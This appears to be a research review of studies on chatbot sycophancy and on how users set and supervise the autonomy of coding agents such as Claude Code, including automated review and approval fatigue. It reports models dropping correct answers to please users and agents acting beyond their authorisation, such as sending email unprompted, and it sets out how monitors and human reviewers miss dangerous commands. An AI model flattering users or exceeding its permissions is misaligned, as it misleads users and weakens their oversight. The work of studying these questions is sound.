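These were mostly 2024 models, and newer ones may resist better. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again after the user had stated the opposite preference without giving a reason. Models reversed their view in 5% to 56% of replies, and more capable models generally did so less often. But this test did not make the models warmer, so it can't show whether a warm setting still makes a capable model less accurate.

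### Whether users notice

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, most users did not notice sycophancy even after trying two versions of a chatbot. The 24 students, all fairly new to machine learning, each repaired two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. With the sycophantic chatbot, students spent about 47% of the session relying on unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the other. The programs they repaired with the sycophantic chatbot also performed worse.

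Seventeen students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve of them saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only differences in areas such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. The students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. Some blamed themselves for the poor results, thinking they had asked bad questions.

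Bo and colleagues deliberately made the chatbots alike except when a student was mistaken, so students had fewer clues to tell them apart than they would with a warm and a dry personality. The sample was also small. Students still rated the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for improving their work, so they seem to have noticed that one session went better without working out why.

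Users can also mistake sycophancy for objectivity. According to the United Nations University, participants in another experiment (described in the next part) rated a sycophantic chatbot as just as objective as one that did not automatically agree with them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political discussions in which people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who wants an impartial adviser could therefore pick a sycophantic one by mistake.

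Users may struggle to tell from a single reply whether a model has changed its view to please them. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognise such replies. Given only the reply, the best program was right about 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had told the models not to mention the user's preference, which made the task harder than usual. Unlike the software, a user can also ask the question again in a new conversation without revealing a preference.

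Some users test chatbots for sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts and comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described comparing its answers with those of other chatbots, proposing business ideas they knew were bad, and pretending to be someone else. Some then changed their prompts to get franker replies. These accounts show that ordinary users can detect sycophancy, but not how many do, because people who never notice it wouldn't post about it.

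Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic may not be enough to protect users' judgement. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which a banner warning of sycophancy lowered trust in a chatbot but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on their judgement.

### High ratings and poor results

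The most direct evidence that satisfaction can mislead comes from a study of personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some had a sycophantic chatbot, and the rest had one that did not simply endorse what they had done.

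People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they thought they were in the right, and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain these results.

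Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so the two groups should have been equally at fault on average. At least one group must have misjudged itself, but we can't tell which from the live conversations. In a companion experiment, 804 people read about conflicts in which an online community had judged one person to be in the wrong, and answered as if they were that person. Those who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves two points more in the right than those who read a reply that agreed with the community. If the community was correct, the sycophantic reply made their judgement worse.

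Naveed and Fain found a similar gap between ratings and accuracy. They tested their four versions on neutral questions and then on questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. A separate group of 198 people used the same versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Ratings in the table come from the policy discussions and are on a five-point scale. Writing scores run from 0 to 5.

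| Version of the model | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first | Improvement in the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53% | 82% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Unmodified | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

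A model that abandoned the right answer almost every time still got good ratings. But the people who rated it were discussing matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, and never saw it fail on a question of fact, so they didn't knowingly prefer a less accurate chatbot. A user who picks a model's personality during casual conversation and later asks the model about a medicine is in a similar position.

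The emails improved by similar amounts with all four versions, and the small differences in final quality were not significant. An agreeable manner may do little harm in an easy task where the user already knows roughly what to write. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the accuracy-first version for disagreeing or for how it disagreed. If the wording was the problem, a developer could improve the ratings without giving up accuracy.

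Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence on the other side. Before talking to a chatbot, participants said which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. Even so, people who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations further from their initial leanings than people who decided alone. They were also more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The chatbot's useful information seems to have outweighed its flattery.

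Satisfaction was a better guide there too. The more sycophantic chatbot did less to move people away from their first inclination, and they also enjoyed it less. However, moving away from a first inclination is clearly an improvement only when that inclination was wrong, which is hard to establish for a decision about how much money to give away.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared a chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots that differed in sycophancy. The second comparison is more relevant to someone choosing a setting, because that person has already decided to use a chatbot. The topics also differed, and people may welcome another argument about an investment more readily than one about whether they treated a friend badly.

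### How preferences change over several weeks

Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring considered preference because they followed people for four weeks. Their 2,028 British participants talked to an assigned version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday and rated it after each conversation.

At first, people rated the social versions, which sought a relationship, 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the formal versions, which avoided one. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the social versions and warmed to the formal ones. They never found the social versions more helpful. A user who picked a social version on the first day would therefore tend to overestimate how much they would enjoy it a month later.

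However, people with the social versions showed more signs of attachment. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, a difference that grew over the month, and they became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a social version instead of a formal one, one more person would show this pattern.

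The social versions lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this effect also faded. After four weeks, they had made no measurable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. This gives little reason to call them harmful, but it counts against choosing one to feel less lonely.

The appeal of sycophancy was more lasting. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than people with the neutral one did, and this difference grew. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

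They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), though they didn't spend less time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests the chatbot made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. The effect is small, and the researchers designed the topics around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where sycophancy was most likely to matter. Three weeks is too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade.

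### When comfort is a reasonable choice

The best defence of letting users choose is that manner is partly a matter of taste. In interviews by Bo and colleagues, one student would rather have a rude chatbot because agreement made its answers harder to trust. Two others said a friendly one encouraged them to ask questions, so no single manner would suit all three. A novice who stops asking questions because the replies feel cold may learn less than one who gets an occasional wrong answer from a kinder chatbot.

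People also distinguish between kinds of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a questionnaire that separates several aspects of sycophancy, and reports that people associated excitement, but not obsequiousness, with good qualities in a chatbot. Asking for more enthusiasm is therefore different from asking for more deference, even if a single "friendliness" slider would change both.

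Some people have a clear reason to seek affirmation. Noshin and colleagues found that some Reddit users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation turned to ChatGPT for support. Someone who can't sleep after a funeral may want kindness rather than counterarguments, and may know that the chatbot would say much the same to anyone. If they would still choose an affirming chatbot after considering the alternatives, a designer has little reason to call the choice a mistake.

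This defence is strongest for tone. The Decoder reports that when Cheng and colleagues varied whether replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, the style did not significantly change people's view of their own fault or their willingness to make amends. Both changed when the replies agreed with the user. If a control changed only the tone, users could reasonably set it however they liked.

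Controls that change a model's manner may also change its accuracy. In the warmth experiments, the researchers tried to change only the style of the replies, but the models also became more likely to accept false beliefs. A person who asks for warmth hasn't necessarily agreed to more wrong answers about medicine, especially if nothing on the screen suggests a connection.

### Choices that mislead the user or affect others

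How much weight to give a user's preference depends on what the setting changes and who bears the consequences. Users can follow their own taste in length or cheerfulness because a poor choice there does little harm.

When a setting misleads its user, the user's approval doesn't cover effects they don't know about. The students with the sycophantic chatbot did not choose to keep their misconceptions. To make that choice knowingly, they would have needed to see what the other chatbot would have told them. Someone who knows that a chatbot will take their side, and uses it only to vent, is in a much better position than someone who thinks they are getting a second opinion.

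A user's choice can also harm people who had no part in it. If someone discusses a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot and then never apologises, the friend is worse off too. Cheng and colleagues measured only what people intended to do, so the actual harm could be smaller. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that talking once to a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more than talking to a neutral one did. Harm to others is therefore plausible but less certain than the effect on users' opinion of themselves. Such harm would be easier to establish in professional work. If a doctor picks a warm manner and the model then makes more medical errors, the patient is at risk.

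A user can keep the same setting in all of these situations. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). A user who turns up the warmth while planning a holiday may still have it on when they ask who was to blame for an argument with their partner.

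## How users set the autonomy of AI agents

As people gain experience with coding agents, they tend to let the agents do more without asking. Approving every action may be less safe than it looks, because people often approve actions without reading them. In one test with 1,053 people, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command.

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run programs on the user's own computer. It covers both which setting people choose and how well they review the agent's actions under it. Someone who chooses a permissive setting can still watch the agent more closely than someone who chooses a cautious one.

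### Four settings for a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent may read files, edit some of them, run tests, install software and delete what it no longer needs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user decides how much of this requires permission. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describe four main arrangements:

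| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to act | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent stops before most edits, commands and uses of the network | Approves or refuses every time |
| Standing permission | Actions that match a rule go ahead, and the agent asks about the rest | Writes a rule, or clicks "don't ask again" |
| Automated review ("auto mode") | A second AI model allows or blocks the action | Steps in occasionally, mainly after repeated blocks |
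| No prompts ("bypass permissions") | The action goes ahead | Watches, interrupts or checks the work afterwards |

Users who choose automated review delegate the reviewing as well as the work. This arrangement doesn't fit Sheridan's scale, in which only a person can veto an action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the automated review works:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project's own folder.
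2. For most other actions, the second model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong.
3. The second model makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the case again more carefully.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

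The second model must judge whether the user authorised this particular action, a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. For example, a request to clean up old branches (separate versions of a program's code) is too vague to authorise deleting branches on a shared server.

### Which settings users choose

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By the time users had completed 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

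Experience may not be the only cause, because heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the report came out had averaged about five a day.

In later data, many users gave the agent broad permission. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed.

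Many of the standing permissions were broader than they looked. A common kind lets the agent run any program in Python or a similar language, which allows it to do almost anything, including deleting files or sending them to someone else. Anthropic reports that 43% had a rule of this kind and another 5% allowed every shell command. These seem to be shares of all active command-line users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a standing permission wrote a very broad one.

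These users behaved differently from the operators in the automation experiments, who mostly settled on a middle level and rarely left it. Manual approval was Claude Code's default when Anthropic collected these data, and many users abandoned it. This is probably in part because a programmer on manual approval may have to answer dozens of prompts a day, while an operator who leaves a level alone can forget about it. Changing the setting is also very easy when the prompt includes an option to stop further prompts. In Kirlik's terms, one of the most permissive options has the shortest set-up time.

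People choose more cautiously when they set rules before seeing any prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Before the day began, 35 of them set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. In 114 of the 140 rules, they required the assistant to ask. In 16 they barred it from acting, and in only 10 they let it go ahead.

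The difference could have other causes. Yan's participants supervised only 18 actions, so asking about each one took little time. Programmers may also understand the risks better, or feel more confident about repairing any damage.

A standing permission is weak evidence of what the user wants. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues likewise warn designers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that permission depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well the person knew the agent and where the agent was running. A rule that allows every Python program can't account for any of these factors.

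### How well people review each action

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex. The 97% figure alone isn't enough to show that, because if 98% of the actions were harmless and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them.

The contrast with plans is more suggestive, because it shows that users do sometimes object. But rejecting a plan can be a milder objection than refusing a command, since a user who likes most of a plan may reject it to get one part changed.

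Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs across products and finds that most prompts show a raw command on a single line. Even a short command may not show what it will do. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the agent asks to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but the script could contain any instructions.

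Anthropic directly tested how people review permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

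The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures give the following breakdown:

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having the testers check the commands as well would hardly have improved on automated review. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers were least effective where a second opinion would have been most useful, refusing only 6 of the 116 commands that automated review missed.

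The testers may still have been able to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless commands, but Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one. In signal detection theory, this corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8 and a strong bias towards approving. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have caught about 65% of dangerous commands but also refused 35% of harmless ones, too many for most people to get work done.

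Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many prompts. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest throughout, unless the researchers randomized when the dangerous commands appeared.

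### How far the tester study applies to real work

Anthropic has an interest in the result. It built the automated review, paid for the test and published the figures in the announcement that made automated review the default. It also benefits if customers let its agent work for longer. Anthropic staff told Willison, an independent software developer, that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. This suggests they believe in it, but it does not replace an outside test.

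The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose agent can reach a company's customer database. But people may take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

Planting one dangerous command in each session is realistic in that such requests are rare in ordinary work. But one command per person isn't enough to measure how careful each person was. A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none, or that everyone read about one prompt in seven. In the first case, it would make sense to find and train the careless reviewers, while the second would suggest that almost nobody can keep reading every prompt.

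Automated review may also catch clearly dangerous commands more easily than real mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code went beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote of that version that automated review was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and that it was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The tester study doesn't contradict Anthropic's assessment, because it compares automated review with typical reviewers.

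Yan's experiment provides an independent comparison, with very different results:

| | Anthropic's tester study | Yan's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions | One per session | 7 of 18 actions |
| Typical example | A clearly dangerous command | Buying $12 travel insurance that nobody asked for |
| Stopped when people approved each action | 13.6% | 59.6% |
| Stopped with automated review | 89% | 53.9% |

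People probably did better in Yan's experiment partly because unwanted actions were common and the prompts described them in plain language. The session was also too short to cause much fatigue. Even the 59.6% stop rate may understate how carefully people read, because some of the unwanted actions were harmless or even welcome. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they stopped 68% of the unwanted actions.

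Automated review did no better than people in this experiment because it left the final decision to the participants. The reviewing model flagged all seven unwanted actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. Claude Code's automated review blocks the action first, so the outcome depends less on the user's attention.

The people who set their own rules did worst. The share of unwanted actions they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action, even though they answered 11 prompts on average instead of 18. They had mostly told the assistant to ask, and when it did, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Approval fatigue can't easily explain this result, because they had fewer prompts to answer. Setting the rules may have made them feel that the risky cases were already under control, though Yan did not test this. Yan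 also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Keeping control despite high trust

People often say they would keep control even of an AI they trust. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, tested this with 56 students, most of them in computer science and engineering. Each student watched seven videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw an answer that they believed came from an AI, rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, and chose how they would use it for a similar task in future:

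| Trust rating | Trials | Would reject the AI's help | Would use it and check the result | Would delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 175 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

Students chose to keep control in 172 of the 217 trials (79.3%) in which they reported high trust, defined as a rating of 3 or 4. However, a student's odds of choosing a more permissive option were about 15 times higher when their trust was one point above their own average.

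The students never had to do the checking they promised, which may explain why their answers seem to conflict with the large share of Claude Code sessions that run without approval. Saying "I would check" took no time, and their choice had no effect on the next task. Many users of coding agents might say the same and then stop checking after dozens of prompts. The option to check was also the middle one of three, which may have attracted students who were unsure.

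The study found an early hint of the same drift. With each successive task, the odds of students choosing a more permissive option rose by 22%, even after controlling for trust, which did not rise steadily over the session. Chiatti and colleagues can't tell whether the students were learning, getting comfortable with the AI or getting tired. Still, people may give an AI more autonomy as they use it without coming to trust it more.

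*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) examined how people react when an agent acts without asking. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing a preview, and all 20 students objected. On a five-point scale, their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks.

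Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it had asked permission before acting. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have waited for a final check. But the email task also had the lowest success rating (3.70 out of 5, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so disappointment with the email itself may have contributed.

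High stakes alone did not make students want to approve the agent's actions. They were no keener to do so when the agent checked which file to hand in for a graded assignment, the highest-stakes task, than in low-stakes tasks. The agent only identified the file, and the student could check its answer before submitting. The email, by contrast, went to another person and could not be recalled.

The students did not choose the agent's settings, and they gave their views after a single surprise rather than after weeks of prompts. Their answers are still compatible with how Claude Code's users behave. Someone can want an agent to ask before it sends an email but be annoyed when it asks before every file search. If it asks before both, the easiest way to stop the file-search prompts may also stop the email prompts.

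### Complacency or a competent shift to monitoring

Experienced users may approve fewer actions because they have become complacent, or because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic favours the second explanation. It argues that new users check each action before it runs and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises governments against requiring people to approve every action. Such a requirement would also make Anthropic's product less convenient.

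The main evidence for this explanation, the rise in interruptions, is fairly weak. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the same figures show that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Interruptions could also rise without anyone becoming more watchful. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, so they have little need to interrupt. Suppose these users interrupt in 1% of turns, and users without prompts interrupt in 21%. If the share of turns without prompts grows from 20% to 40%, the average interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, as it did in Anthropic's data. The real gap between the two groups is probably too small to explain the whole rise, but it could explain part of it.

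Experienced users may also interrupt less often per action, even though they interrupt more often per turn. If a new user's turns contain ten actions each, interrupting in 5% of turns means one interruption per 200 actions. If an experienced user's turns contain 30 actions each, interrupting in 9% of turns means one per about 333 actions.

Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, classified by Anthropic's own model, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also cannot interrupt a command in time if it finishes in a fraction of a second. Monitoring works best for mistakes that develop slowly or that the user can undo. Programmers can often test code and restore an earlier version, but they cannot take back an email sent to a client.

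Turning prompts off is not necessarily complacent, because reading them can take more time than it saves. Suppose that one prompt in 2,000 asks for something harmful and that reading each prompt takes five seconds. A reviewer who catches every harmful action spends about 2.8 hours reading for each one caught. A reviewer who catches only 13.6%, as the testers did, spends about 20 hours. Unless a typical accident takes more than 20 hours to repair, the second reviewer would save time by turning the prompts off, and could use some of that time to make backups. A programmer working in a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can't reach anything important, has even less to gain from prompts.

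That reasoning fails if a single accident could be ruinous or would mainly harm other people. It also depends on users knowing how often harmful requests occur, which is hard to learn once they have stopped checking.

There is little data on outcomes, though it would be more informative than data on settings. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review.

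That result favours automated review over manual approval, but it doesn't cover users who turned off both. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own settings, so those on manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged sessions with automated review more than 2.6 times as often as those with manual approval, serious harm would have been more common with automated review overall.

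*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them (28%), the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompts did not tell the user enough. To judge how dangerous it is to turn prompts off, we would also need to know how many users did so and had no problems. If a quarter of all the agents' sessions ran without prompts, as in Claude Code, 28% is roughly the share of reports we would expect if turning prompts off made no difference.

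A randomised experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would assign some users to approve each action and others to work without approval prompts. They would count the harmful actions that took effect per completed task, and measure how long users took to notice them and repair the damage. They would also have to record whether the agent could reach anything valuable, because leaving actions unchecked can be sensible in a sandbox but reckless on a live system.

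To find out how supervision changes with experience, researchers could follow the same users for several months and occasionally plant a harmless mistake in the agent's work. If experienced users without approval prompts caught as many of these mistakes as they had when approving each action, and early enough to prevent damage, they would have shifted competently to monitoring. If they interrupted the agent more but caught fewer mistakes, the extra interruptions would not indicate good supervision.

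### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Both explanations assume that users can still supervise well if they try. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

They first argue that an agent's user has to follow its plan, judge each request and foresee side effects while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces text and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

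Over time, users do less of the underlying work themselves and lose practice at it. Beginners may never learn the skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a further danger specific to AI models, which developers often train on people's reactions. If developers count a tired user's approval as a success, the model may learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that people approve quickly. That would make careful supervision even harder and lead to more approvals of the same kind.

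The tester study supports the claim that attention declines during a session. It doesn't show a lasting loss of skill, since a tired reviewer may recover after a night's sleep. To argue that skill loss lasts, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own experience and on research into other uses of AI, including an essay-writing experiment. They present the training loop as a possibility rather than something researchers have observed in a deployed agent.

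Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users could be an early sign of adaptation, but harder tasks could equally explain it.

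Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and records of the agent's actions would only partly solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely and a fluent explanation can make a wrong action look right. They think employers also need to provide breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI. In Yan's experiment, people approved many actions that nobody had requested, even when the actions were clearly described, though some may have been happy with the extras.

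The last objection is that human supervision will become unnecessary as developers get better at making models do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on users' approval can't be relied on to produce it if users approve things carelessly. Their answer is weaker against the narrower claim that an automated reviewer, even an imperfect one, could do better than a person who catches one dangerous command in seven.

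Anthropic and Mitchell et al. both observe that people review agents' actions badly. Anthropic concludes that software should do most of the reviewing, while Mitchell et al. conclude that people need better conditions for doing it. The tester study doesn't show which view is right, because it compared automated review only with people answering ordinary prompts. Adding a group of testers who had fewer prompts, regular breaks and a plain description of each command's effects would show how much of the failure came from the conditions.

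## Designs that help users choose or limit the choice

Designers can do a lot about poor settings without removing the control, though every remedy has a drawback. People who practise with a faulty system get better at catching the kind of fault they practised on, but not other kinds. Automation that took over from distracted drivers kept them in their lane, but they looked away from the road more. Defaults and fixed limits protect users who never think about a setting, but hinder users who need something different.

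Suppose an office worker uses an AI agent to tidy project files and has to choose whether to let it delete files without asking. Each remedy would change this choice differently. The numbers in this example are invented.

### Showing the consequences first

The mildest remedy keeps every option open and shows the user what each would do. On the simulated inspection line, students who saw how often the alarm would be right chose better thresholds than students who saw nothing. For file deletion, the software could go back over a month in which the agent asked every time and calculate what would have happened under the other settings. Suppose the agent asked 400 times and the worker refused eight of the requests:

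| Setting | Requests | Reading time, at five seconds each | Unwanted deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every deletion | 400 | 33 minutes | 0 |
| Ask only outside the project folder | 30 | 2.5 minutes | 2 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A button labelled "always allow" doesn't show the worker how much time each setting saves or how many unwanted deletions it lets through. Moving from the first setting to the second saves about 31 minutes and lets through two unwanted deletions, which is worthwhile if recovering each file takes less than about 15 minutes. Moving from the second to the third saves only another two and a half minutes and lets through six more, so it is worthwhile only if recovering each file takes less than 25 seconds.

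The worker's carelessness may have distorted the record that the preview relies on. Someone who approved most requests without reading them will have refused very few, so the preview will make "never ask" look safe. Counting the files that the worker later restored would be better, though it would miss losses that nobody has noticed yet. A month without losses is also almost no evidence about the risk of a disaster that happens once in ten years.

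Figures can also mislead users into aiming for a percentage that looks respectable instead of the smallest total loss, as many of the inspection-line students did. Expressing interruptions and mistakes in minutes lost might help, because it puts both on one scale.

### Practising with failures

Another approach is to keep the same options but try to improve the user's judgement. Several experiments have done this with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid detects faults, diagnoses their causes and proposes repairs. Operators can check the diagnosis against the raw readings before accepting it.

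Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to use a diagnostic aid and told them all that it could fail and that they should check it. In training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter made sure that they found out. For the others, it worked perfectly. In the test, the aid detected nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures.

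When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the rates were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training. Training is safer because users experience their first failure where it can't hurt anyone.

But the training had a narrow effect. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that used the opposite training. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look harder for faults when the aid reported none.

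A later experiment with the same kind of task tested whether the effects of training last. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, missed faults, or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they returned for a three-hour test in which the aid failed in both ways. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. The training also led to different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test.

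If this carries over to file deletion, a worker who has seen the agent delete the wrong file in a practice folder will probably check deletions more carefully. They may still not notice when it overwrites a good file with an old version, so the practice would have to include both kinds of error.

In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 students worked with the AutoCAMS aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half of them had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of these 44 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen an earlier wrong diagnosis.

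Nearly all of that difference came from the shorter sessions. When the aid had given five correct diagnoses before the final one, none of the 22 students with an early failure followed the wrong advice, compared with six of the 22 without. After 20 correct diagnoses, two students with an early failure followed it, compared with three without. These counts are too small to prove that the benefit wears off, but they are a reason to repeat the practice now and then.

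Checking did not always help, either. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A designer who makes users open a list of files before deleting the files therefore can't be sure that they have taken it in.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. This conclusion is stronger than the AutoCAMS results support. In those experiments, experiencing failures reduced errors, though some people continued to make them.

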